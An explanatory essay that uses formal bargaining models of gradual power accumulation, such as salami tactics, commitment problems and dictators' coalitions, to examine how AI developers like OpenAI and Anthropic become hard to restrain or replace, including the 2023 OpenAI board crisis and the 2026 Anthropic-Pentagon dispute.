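If a ruler's generals win a province in return for their loyalty, they can use its taxes to pay for more soldiers and make a larger demand next year. The ruler may see this coming and refuse to give up even a village. The outcome of such a contest is hard to guess because each side's best move depends on what it expects the other to do later, so political scientists and economists have built formal models of it.

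### Bargaining over the sources of power

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models two states that divide a territory. In each round, the first state announces a new division, for example by moving its troops across the border. The second state either accepts the division or goes to war. War harms both states, and the winner keeps the whole territory permanently.

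The first state's chance of winning is p(x), where x is its share of the territory before its latest grab, because it has not had time to draw taxes or recruits from the new land. If the second state accepts the grab, the larger share determines the odds in the next round. Accepting keeps the peace for a round, but it may leave the second state weaker afterwards.

Fearon found that the two states never fight if they can divide the land as finely as they like, the odds of winning a war change smoothly as land changes hands, and neither side enjoys gambling. The first state can always find a demand so small that the second would do no better by fighting over it. This is known as *salami tactics* because the first state takes one thin slice at a time.

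The long-run outcome depends on how strongly land affects the odds of winning a war. If a little more land makes winning much more likely, the side that starts out clearly ahead eventually gets all or nearly all of it. If extra land makes little difference, the two sides settle near an even split, because a state that keeps losing land becomes more willing to fight. A state with 10% of the territory and a 30% chance of winning a war for all of it has little to lose by fighting, so its neighbour has to make concessions.

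Fearon thought the same problem could arise between companies that threaten each other with price wars, if a company with a larger market share would do better in one.

### A worked example

In a simplified, short-sighted version of the model, both sides consider only the current round. Let the first state's chance of winning be

p = 0.5 + k(x − 0.5),

within the limits of 0 and 1. The number k measures how strongly the share affects the odds. If k is 1.5, one more percentage point of land adds 1.5 points to the chance of victory.

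Suppose that fighting costs the second state 0.05, a twentieth of what the whole territory is worth. If it fights, it can expect 1 − p − 0.05. The first state takes as much as it can without starting a war, so it leaves the second state exactly that amount. Its own next share is therefore

next x = 0.5 + k(x − 0.5) + 0.05,

capped at 1. The table starts with a first state that is slightly ahead.

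| Round | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.575 | 0.60 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.588 | 0.65 | 0.738 |
| 3 | 0.594 | 0.70 | 0.906 |
| 4 | 0.597 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Long run | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

When k is 0.5, the gains shrink and the first state settles at 0.6. It would end up there even if it had started at 0.9, because the second state would threaten war until it got some land back. When k is 1.5, each gain is larger than the one before, and the second state is gone after four rounds.

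When k is 1.5, the outcome depends on the starting share. The tipping point is 0.4, where the next share equals the current one. If the first state starts at 0.38, it has to give up land every round to avoid a war, until it has only 0.05 left. It keeps that much because the second state would spend as much on a war as the remaining land is worth.

When k is exactly 1, the second state disappears after nine rounds, but this result depends on the first state making all the demands. Fearon showed that the results for higher and lower values of k hold, for most starting points, under any bargaining procedure that lets both sides choose war in any round, as long as land keeps moving in one direction. As in the urn model, the outcome depends on whether an advantage brings a more than proportional gain.

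People who plan ahead resist harder, because they know that giving way now will weaken them later. In Fearon's full model, both sides value the next round at δ times the current one. Each round multiplies the first state's distance from the tipping point, or from the settlement, by

B = k / (1 − δ + δk).

If δ is 0, B equals k, as in the short-sighted version. If δ is 0.9 and k is 1.5, B is only about 1.03. The first state then moves from 0.55 to 0.552 in the first round and needs more than 50 rounds to take everything. But B is above 1 whenever k is above 1, so foresight delays the second state's elimination without preventing it. Something outside the model, such as a new ally or an invention that makes defence easier, might still interrupt the process.

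Foresight helps the second state more when k is 0.5. The first state's share of the land then settles at 0.51 instead of 0.6, so it loses land if it starts at 0.55.

### When the weaker side would rather fight

Salami tactics can fail when a small gain brings a sudden jump in strength. Suppose two states hold equal territories on opposite banks of a river, and the first has a 60% chance of winning a war. It wants more than half the land because it could expect to win more than half by fighting. But any foothold on the far bank would raise its chance of winning to 90%.

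If the second state fights now, it can expect slightly less than 40% of the land's value, after subtracting the war's losses. If it gives up a strip of riverbank, it can soon expect only about 10%. Both states would prefer a permanent 60–40 split to a war, but the first state can't credibly promise to stop at 60%, because once across the river it could demand more and get it. Fearon mentions the Golan Heights as territory that might strengthen its holder in this way.

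Researchers call this a *commitment problem*. Both sides would gain from a deal, but at least one would later have a reason to break it, and nobody can enforce it. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argued that large, rapid shifts in power cause bargaining to break down in this way, and that the same mechanism explains preventive wars and some pre-emptive attacks. A state that expects to be much weaker next year may fight this year, even though it knows that the war will destroy some of what the two sides are fighting over.

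Powell's example is Britain before the Second World War. For much of the 1930s, British leaders were unsure what Hitler wanted, and they made a series of concessions. After he occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia in 1939, they became more confident that they understood his aims but also readier to fight, so uncertainty can't be the whole explanation for the war.

Powell also describes a reason to fight even when power isn't shifting. A state that has to pay for a large army every year to deter its rival may decide that one war would be cheaper. Anyone who resists a patient opponent has a similar problem, because they can never stop putting effort into staying alert.

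### How a first among equals becomes unremovable

A ruler also bargains with the people who helped him into office. *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (Svolik 2009) models a dictator who can use his position to take power from his allies, and allies who can threaten a coup to deter him. The allies see only part of what he does, so they may not know whether he has broken their agreement. Because a coup is dangerous for them, they may not act when they are unsure, and each time he gets away with taking more, their threat becomes weaker.

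Svolik calls a dictatorship *contested* while the allies can still credibly threaten to remove the dictator, and *established* once they can't.

A calculation in Boix and Svolik's *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* helps explain how a ruler's small gains can add up to dominance. Suppose a government needs the support of people who control 60% of the power in the country. A ruler who controls 10% himself needs allies who control another 50%. The people he leaves out control 40%, so a rival government would need to win over allies who control 20%, or two-fifths of the allies' power. As the ruler's own share grows, he needs fewer allies, but his rivals still need the same 20%, which is a larger fraction of his allies' power.

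| Ruler's own share of power | Share his allies provide | Fraction of allies who must defect |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 40% |
| 20% | 40% | 50% |
| 30% | 30% | 67% |
| 40% | 20% | 100% |

In general, if a government needs a share κ of the power and the ruler controls λ, the fraction of allies who must defect is

ρ = (2κ − 1) / (κ − λ).

Above 40% in this example, nobody can form a government without the ruler, and above 60% he can govern alone.

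Each ally also has to guess what the others will do. In the model, an ally joins a rebellion only if the challenger appears to offer more than ρ(b + r), where b is what the ally gets from the current ruler, r is the punishment for a failed rebellion, and ρ is higher when the ruler controls more of the power. Suppose b and r are both 1. When the ruler controls 10% of the power, a challenger can win allies by offering slightly more than 0.8, which is less than they get now. When the ruler controls 40%, the challenger has to offer more than twice what they get now.

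Few rulers should get that far, because the first grabs are the riskiest. Suppose a ruler needs four grabs to become secure, and that his allies have a 40% chance of removing him after the first, 30% after the second, 20% after the third and 10% after the fourth. His chance of surviving all four is

0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 30%.

A ruler who can do this sum may decide not to start.

Svolik also compiled data on dictatorships from 1946 to 2008. Insiders removed 205 of the 303 dictators who lost power unconstitutionally, or about two-thirds. Popular uprisings removed far fewer. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) reports that about two-thirds of all leadership changes in dictatorships over the same period broke official rules or established conventions. Almost half involved the military.

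These figures fit the idea that a dictator's allies are his main danger, but they don't show that the allies were reacting to a power grab. Some probably just wanted his job. The 303 also exclude dictators who died of natural causes in office, some of whom were among the most secure.

Boix and Svolik argue that councils and parties can help allies keep a ruler in check. If the leadership meets regularly and reviews the accounts, allies can tell whether the ruler is cheating them or the treasury really is empty. This makes them less likely to rebel by mistake, which benefits both sides. But it works only while the allies can still remove the ruler. Once they can't, he may ignore the council or use it for his own purposes.

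In other circumstances, a ruler may stop gaining power before he becomes impossible to remove. *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics* (Luo, 2023) models a ruler who sometimes gets a chance to increase his power and an opposition that sometimes gets a chance to fight him. No court can enforce an agreement between them, but a limit on the ruler's power can still hold if he knows that the opposition will fight once he exceeds it. This works only if the most power he could physically obtain is neither extremely high nor extremely low. Even then, mutual suspicion can ruin the arrangement, because an opposition that expects him to seize more power may attack first.

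### Stalin and his colleagues

Joseph Stalin became general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party in 1922. This seemingly administrative job gave him a large say in who got posts throughout the party. *And Then There Was One!* (2012), a chapter in Svolik's book on dictatorship, quotes a historian who described the early Stalin as "an obscure associate of more radiant revolutionaries".

He defeated those revolutionaries one group at a time. He first worked with Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev against Leon Trotsky, whom they considered the greater danger. He then joined Nikolai Bukharin against Zinoviev and Kamenev, and by the end of 1929 he had forced Bukharin out of the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body. Lenin had dictated a letter in the winter of 1922–23 urging the party to replace Stalin as general secretary. After Lenin died in 1924, the other leaders discussed the letter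 and kept Stalin in the job.

According to Boix and Svolik, the Politburo worked as a collective leadership until the purges of 1936–38. During those years Stalin had Zinoviev, Kamenev and Bukharin executed. Khrushchev revealed in 1956 that the regime had arrested and shot 98 of the 139 members and candidates elected to the Central Committee in 1934. The last stage of Stalin's rise was violent, but he had reached it through a series of ordinary political manoeuvres.

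The Politburo's formal rules hardly changed after the purges, but in practice Stalin made the main decisions with four to eight people he picked, often late at night and with nobody keeping a record. He also decided when they met and what they discussed.

Boix and Svolik cite two periods that help show whether Stalin's power or something else had weakened the Politburo. His associates gained more independence during the Second World War, and he attacked several of them as soon as it ended. Between 1950 and 1952, poor health often kept him away from Moscow, and the others held 38 to 42 formal meetings a year without him, with fixed memberships and agendas.

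This fits the model, but regular meetings are also a natural way to run the country while Stalin was away. Stalin is only one case, and the data on other dictators are a better guide to how rarely allies lose the ability to remove a leader.

### When fear of later steps blocks the first

After Stalin died in March 1953, the other Soviet leaders arrested Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the security services, and executed him that December. A model by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin may explain why people leave a dangerous colleague alone while a more powerful one is still around.

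Gehlbach and colleagues describe a model in which the members of a group divide a prize in proportion to their power. Any members who together have more power than the rest can expel the others and take their share, and nobody can make a binding promise not to do so again.

Suppose Anna has 3 units of power, Boris 4 and Clara 5. Anna and Boris could expel Clara, and Anna's share would rise from 25% to 43%. But Boris is stronger than Anna and would then expel her, so she refuses. The other pairs fail for the same reason, so all three stay.

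If Dmitri joins with a power of 10, he is stronger than any two of the others combined, so anyone who helps him expel a third person will be expelled next. The other three have a combined power of 12, so they can expel Dmitri even though he is the strongest member. They can then live together safely, because none of them will dare to start another round.

If a fifth member, Elena, has a power of 20, the other four could expel her with their combined 22. But Dmitri won't help, because the other three would then expel him. Those three are too weak to expel Elena without him, so she stays. In the Soviet version, Elena is Stalin and Dmitri is Beria. Fear of later expulsions can therefore protect a leader as well as restrain one.

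Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin later applied this idea to constitutions. Suppose a king gets 5 a year from absolute rule, and would get 8 if he shared power with a parliament of wealthy citizens. But after a year the parliament would extend the vote to everyone, and he would get only 2 a year from then on. Without discounting future years, he would be even with absolute rule after two years and fall another 3 behind every year after that. A patient king therefore refuses to share power, although he would prefer sharing it with the wealthy if that arrangement could last.

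In Fearon's main model, by contrast, the same fear makes the first step smaller but doesn't block it, because land can be divided into slices of any size, while a king can't easily create a small fraction of a parliament. Fearon also examined land that states can't divide finely. If the players care enough about the future, either nothing changes or they go to war, because even the smallest possible concession has lasting consequences. Rules that force a leader to ask for power in large, obvious pieces could therefore make gradual accumulation harder.

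### Which small steps go unanswered

In the late 1940s the Hungarian communist leader Mátyás Rákosi said he had got his rivals to abandon ever larger parts of their own party, "cutting them off like slices of salami". *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) models when this approach is attractive. In the model, a state first decides whether to attempt a *fait accompli*, a limited step taken without its rival's consent. The rival then accepts the result or retaliates, perhaps with economic sanctions rather than war.

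The rival accepts a step if the harm it would suffer by retaliating outweighs the influence it could expect to save. Suppose a step takes 10 units of influence from the rival, and the rival fears it will lose another 20 later if it does nothing. If retaliation has a 50% chance of preventing both losses, it is worth at most 15 units. If the state persuades its rival that no further step is coming, retaliation is worth only 5.

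In Maass's model, a state is most likely to use such tactics when:

- retaliation would be costly for the rival;
- the rival would probably fail to reverse the step;
- the step itself is cheap;
- the rival has little fear of further steps;
- the state expects the step to create chances for more.

The last two conditions are hard to meet together, because the state hopes to gain more while its rival believes it won't try. The state therefore has a reason to describe each step as its last, or to blame somebody else for it. In 1810, while Spain was fighting for survival against Napoleon, American settlers in Spanish West Florida seized a fort and declared independence, and the United States annexed much of the area within weeks. By 1819 Spain had agreed to give up the rest of Florida.

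Maass's other case is Russia's interventions in Georgia and Ukraine during the 2000s and 2010s. Both brought substantial gains, so they don't show how often such tactics fail. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 provoked much heavier sanctions and far more military aid to Ukraine than the seizure of Crimea had in 2014, as one would expect from the model when a state tries to take too much at once.

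*The easiest pathway to control is through executive power*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a national leader who might later command AI-enabled weapons wouldn't need most officials' help to take control. If each step were ambiguous enough, an official who considered the personal risk of resisting would usually do nothing. This matches Maass's first condition, since resistance is risky for the individual even when everyone would benefit from it.

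### What to measure

A growing lead is weaker evidence of future dominance than it seems, because a lead can grow for a while and then level off. Suppose companies that lead their nearest rival by 10 points of market share typically lead by 12 a year later. If companies that lead by 20 points typically lead by 25 a year later, each extra point of lead this year adds 1.3 points next year (a slope of 1.3), and large leads will keep growing. But if companies that lead by 20 points typically lead by only 18 a year later, each extra point adds 0.6 points (a slope of 0.6), and leads will settle at around 15 points.

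Researchers could estimate this slope, which corresponds to B in Fearon's model, from measured leads between AI developers. They would need several years of data covering leads of different sizes. Errors in measuring the leads would usually make the slope look flatter than it is, so a runaway process could look stable.

The cost of resistance is also measurable, for example as what a customer would pay to change suppliers or what a government would lose by banning a product. This cost affects the outcome even when the slope is below 1. If k is 0.5 in the short-sighted example, doubling the second state's cost of fighting from 0.05 to 0.1 raises the first state's final share from 0.6 to 0.7.

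The useful measure of a leader's security within an organisation is how many people would have to act together to remove them. A chief executive whom four of seven directors can dismiss is less secure than one who controls a majority of the votes that elect the directors. If this number rises over the years, the leader is becoming more secure, whatever the formal rules are.

Researchers can also compare how fast a leader's advantage grows with how long others take to notice and respond. If a company's advantage doubles every year and a regulator takes three years to act on a concern, the advantage will have grown eightfold by the time the regulator acts.

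## How do AI developers become hard to restrain or replace?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was not very secure in 2023, judged by how many people would have had to act together to remove him. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board still controlled the company that made ChatGPT. Any four of the six directors could dismiss him. Investors had no vote, and OpenAI had advised them to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Four directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he had his job back within five days.

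### Five days at OpenAI

On Friday 17 November, the board announced that it had removed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications" with it. It gave the public no examples. It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Altman's co-founder Greg Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigned that evening. Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return.

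Talks failed on Sunday, and the board appointed a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear. Within hours, Microsoft announced it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new research group. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, supplied its computing power and held a licence to much of its technology, so the group could have continued OpenAI's work from roughly the same point.

On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. One signatory, Ilya Sutskever, was a director who had voted to remove Altman three days earlier. Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return under a new board, and only one of the four directors who had removed him kept a seat. Altman initially had no board seat and agreed to an outside investigation. In March 2024 the law firm running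 it concluded that his conduct had not required his removal, and he rejoined the board.

Emerson's account of dependence explains why OpenAI's staff wouldn't obey the directors, who had the legal right to give them orders. Without the staff, the directors would have had nobody to improve the company's software. The staff could manage without the directors because Microsoft had offered them jobs. Many also had money at stake because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's removal had put the deal in doubt. Their threat to leave worked, as a similar threat had for the Italian socialist deputies who resigned in 1906.

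Altman and his allies exercised power, not just influence, because they got what they wanted even though the board resisted. But this was power over one small board, which might well have won if it had published its reasons and lined up a successor the staff trusted.

### The case for staying in front

In their letter, the employees complained that directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. The staff found this outrageous, although a nonprofit founded to protect humanity could in principle reach that conclusion. The opposite idea, that a well-meaning developer has to keep going, predates the letter and is the main justification AI companies give for their position.

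OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy alone would not be enough. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, gave a fuller argument in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). It said that powerful AI is probably coming whatever any one company does, that researchers need very capable models to study the dangers of such models, and that governments and rivals pay more attention to a company that has them. It concluded that a careful company can do more good by developing leading models than by holding back.

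Some developers apply the same argument to countries, with China in place of the careless company. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that democracies should secure a clear lead in AI and then offer to share the benefits with countries that joined them. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI argued against a Chinese lead and also asked for relief from state AI laws and for freedom to train models on copyrighted material. OpenAI may have been sincere about China, but the argument also served the company's interests.

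One episode supports AI companies' argument that if one of them holds back, a rival will go ahead. Anthropic had a working version of Claude, its AI model, in the summer of 2022 but didn't release it, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race started anyway. Anthropic's restraint delayed the race by a few months at most and gave OpenAI the first-mover advantage.

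Whether a careful company reduces risk by joining the race depends on how its presence affects the other companies. Suppose a careless leader has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful one has a 6% chance. If a careful company joins and has an even chance of leading, the average risk falls to 8%. But a new competitor may also make everyone hurry. If hurrying raises the two figures to 14% and 9%, the average becomes 11.5%, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out. Nobody has measured how much hurrying each company causes, so neither its founders nor its critics can show whether its entry raised or lowered the risk.

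The justification also has no natural end. The Delian League's members never settled when their revenge on Persia would be complete, and AI companies haven't said when a careful developer could safely stop leading. The justification applies both to a company that needs more money to catch up and to one that has to keep its lead. OpenAI did promise in its charter to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, but OpenAI decides whether a project qualifies.

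### Limits that became expensive

A company that accepts limits on itself gives people a reason to trust it with more power. Whether it deserves that trust depends on what it does when those limits start to conflict with its interests.

In 2019 OpenAI created a company under its nonprofit to raise money. The company's first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to drop this arrangement and turn the company into a public benefit corporation, a business whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit would have lost control of the company. OpenAI said it needed far more capital than it had once imagined and that investors at this scale wanted ordinary shares.

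Former employees, law professors and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton replied in an open letter in April 2025. They argued that the nonprofit's control was a safeguard OpenAI had promised the public, meant to stop the pursuit of profit from overriding the mission. Investors' dislike of it, they said, was not a good reason to remove it. They asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, to step in. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control.

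OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, which removed the caps on profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and a safety committee can halt the release of a model.

OpenAI and its investors could change the profit cap without anyone else's agreement, and they removed it once it made raising money harder. Nonprofit control survived because two public officials could have blocked its removal. It is uncertain how much that control restrains the company, since the 2023 board had formal control too. The foundation's wealth now also depends on the company's share price, so directors who slowed the company down would lose their charity a great deal of money.

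Anthropic's best-known limit on itself was a promise, in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind what those models could do. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

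Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead". Anthropic instead promised regular public reports on risk and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

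Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, told Time that he understood the change but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment causes alarm. A fixed threshold at least forces a developer to make a decision when a model reaches it.

A rule of pausing only from a clear lead can also fail when every company adopts it. Suppose four companies with this rule are within a few months of one another, and all come to think the next model is too dangerous. None has a significant lead, so none pauses. Anthropic would fairly answer that this is why it wants governments to set rules for everyone. But until they do, the promise applies mainly when pausing would do a company little competitive harm.

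No public evidence shows that Anthropic's old policy was about to force a pause, so the company removed its promise to pause before anyone could see whether it would keep it. Anthropic now has much more discretion over whether to stop. It could still pause, as both Anthropic and OpenAI did with some training later in 2026.

### The Department of War and Anthropic

On the day the new policy took effect, Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the American secretary of war, about two limits that Anthropic did keep. Judge Rita Lin set out the uncontested facts of the dispute in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

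American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic had obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement with the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, worth up to $200 million. Until the dispute it was the only AI provider in the department's classified cloud, according to Mint's *Anthropic shut out of US defence deals?*

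The contract forbade two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to operate lethal weapons on its own, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

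At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin later noted that invoking the Act would have meant Anthropic was essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger.

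Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments like Hegseth's six months to phase them out. Hegseth also announced that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity with Anthropic", which would have barred military suppliers from buying Claude even for non-military work. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March his under secretary, Emil Michael, was still sending Amodei draft contract language and told him, "I think we are very close here."

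The contract gave the department little leverage over Anthropic, since it was worth at most about $100 million a year. Anthropic feared that the wider ban would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026, at least 20 times the contract's annual value. More than 100 business customers asked it what the measures meant for them. Most of the pressure therefore came from government powers that an ordinary customer doesn't have.

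The department also had difficulty giving up Claude. In March, Military Times's *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) quoted the head of a security contractor as saying that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. The developers of Maven, a widely used intelligence and targeting platform, had built workflows for it with Claude. One official said that staff had gone back to Microsoft Excel for some tasks, and some users were slow to switch because they hoped for a settlement. The military kept using Claude in the war with Iran after Hegseth had blacklisted it.

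Yet the department seems to have left faster than those estimates implied. OpenAI and xAI had both signed agreements with it by March. On 31 August it added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to its general AI portal, which already had Google's Gemini (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). By 11 September it was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October, about seven months after the break (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The evidence that the move succeeded comes from the department's own officials, and it isn't quite complete. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, Michael was asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all and replied, "Not for sort of war activities" (relayed by Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

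#### Two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on the first designation. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for publicly criticising official policy, and that the law concerned sabotage by an "adversary". She wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier but not to impose these penalties.

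On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation two to one under a broader 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The majority also thought the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

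The appeals court's reasoning gives legal weight to the fear that an AI developer will withdraw its product. Michael had written that he worried that Anthropic might "cause their software to stop working" in the middle of an operation. Anthropic can't switch off a model that the department already has, or even see how the department uses it. But Anthropic trains each new version, and the judges observed that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber," so the department still depends on Anthropic for updates after it has installed a model.

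Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the ban on Claude in the department's supply chain stands, and an injunction blocks the wider measures (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, 2026).

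#### Who had leverage

In February Anthropic and the government could each hurt the other. Anthropic supplied the only model on the classified cloud, and the government could frighten away Anthropic's customers. By September the department had three other suppliers, and Anthropic had lost most of its leverage. This depended on the rivals accepting terms that Anthropic had refused. If they had all insisted on the same two limits, the department could not have got what it wanted by changing suppliers.

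Anthropic had enough power to keep control of its own terms, at considerable expense, but none over military policy, since the department could look for the same uses elsewhere. The expense didn't ruin the company, which raised $81.3 billion by listing on the stock exchange on 19 November. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* describes this as the largest sum any listing has raised.

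A developer that is easy to replace for most purposes can still be hard to replace for a task that needs a capability others lack. The government came to depend on Anthropic again in this way after April, when the company announced Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. According to news reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos while the government was still arguing that Anthropic was too dangerous to supply the military.

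The case is good evidence that a determined state can replace a leading developer, but it also gave the secretary more power over all of them. Judge Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, warned that Anthropic's presumed replacement would face the same choice of accepting the secretary's demands or risking the same label. Anthropic claims in its rehearing petition that the ruling gives him "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic has an interest in putting this strongly, but 80,000 Hours raises the same objection, that controls on AI companies can make it easier for officials to seize power.

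### Agents that are hard to leave

The department had engineers, lawyers and three rival developers eager to help it switch. Ordinary customers have no such help and, at most, a few spare hours. This difference matters more as companies move from chatbots, which people can replace by opening another website, to personal agents, which are harder to replace.

In *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* (November 2026), von Thun argues that agents could give developers the lasting advantage their models no longer provide. He directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. He writes that models have become interchangeable for most tasks, but that an agent learns its user's preferences and works through her bank, calendar, email and social media accounts. To switch to another developer's agent, she has to reconnect these accounts and teach the new agent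 her preferences.

Suppose a rival AI agent would be worth £4 a month more to a user than her current one, but switching would take ten hours of her time, which she values at £15 an hour. Switching would therefore cost her £150, which would take more than three years to recover. If she expects to use an agent for only two more years, the better one would gain her just £96, so she stays. Her current provider could even charge her another £2 a month without losing her. She might never notice that she was stuck, because she is free to leave and simply has a better use for her time each evening.

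The cost of moving also grows with use, because an agent that has worked for someone for five years has more to hand over than one she installed last week. A rule that let her transfer everything in an hour would change the result, since she would recover the £15 cost within four months. Von Thun wants governments to require this kind of compatibility between services.

He also points out that some companies can put their agents in front of people who never chose them. Google bundles Gemini with Search and Android, Meta bundles its Muse agent with WhatsApp and Instagram, and Microsoft bundles Copilot with Office. By bundling their agents, these companies create inertia among users who accept whatever is already on their phone.

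Von Thun offers a forecast rather than measurements, and he concedes that the market for agents is still competitive. Agents might also make switching easier. Software that can fill in forms and read old emails could do most of the ten hours' work, if the company that the user is leaving gives it access. The £150 in the example might then fall to almost nothing, and that prospect gives the company a reason to keep rival agents out. A developer may not use the power that switching costs give it, so the concern arises when a company raises its prices or worsens its terms and its users stay anyway.

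### Are some developers too big to fail?

A company is *too big to fail* when its collapse would hurt so many others that the government would rather rescue it. The British government decided in 1772 that this was true of the East India Company. People began asking whether it was true of AI companies in November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might "backstop" the loans that pay for its chips. She withdrew the remark within a day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees, and mentioned that it had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next eight years.

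David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied that there would be no bailout, because the country had at least five major developers and others would replace any that failed. The Department of War's experience supports him on replacing the service, since its other suppliers were ready within months. A buyer could also presumably keep a bankrupt developer's models and data centres running.

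Sacks's answer doesn't address the financial losses that a developer's failure could cause. If a developer can't pay for computing capacity it has promised to buy, the firms that borrowed to build that capacity may default on their loans, and their lenders would lose money. A rival could take over the developer's customers without taking on its debts. Whether the losses would spread depends on who holds the loans and how much those lenders have borrowed themselves, and outsiders have only partial information about both.

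An AI developer can benefit from the expectation that the government would rescue it, even if no rescue ever happens. Suppose lenders would charge a developer 9% on $100 billion of debt, but accept 6% because they expect the government to step in. The developer saves $3 billion a year, which it can use to grow. A bigger company is more likely to be rescued, so the lenders' expectation could be partly self-fulfilling.

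On 29 October 2026, progressive members of the House of Representatives introduced a resolution declaring that AI companies should get no bailout if the boom collapses. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) calls the resolution a warning, because nobody had proposed a bailout. It may make lenders a little more careful, but Congress could quickly ignore it in a crisis. So far no large AI developer has failed and no government has rescued one, so the claim that some are too big to fail is untested.

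### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their backers have also tried to influence who writes the rules, mostly through super PACs, political groups that may spend unlimited sums on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, supports light federal regulation. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Its main opponent, Public First, favors stricter rules, and its funders include Anthropic and Amodei.

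| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the 2026 midterms | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |

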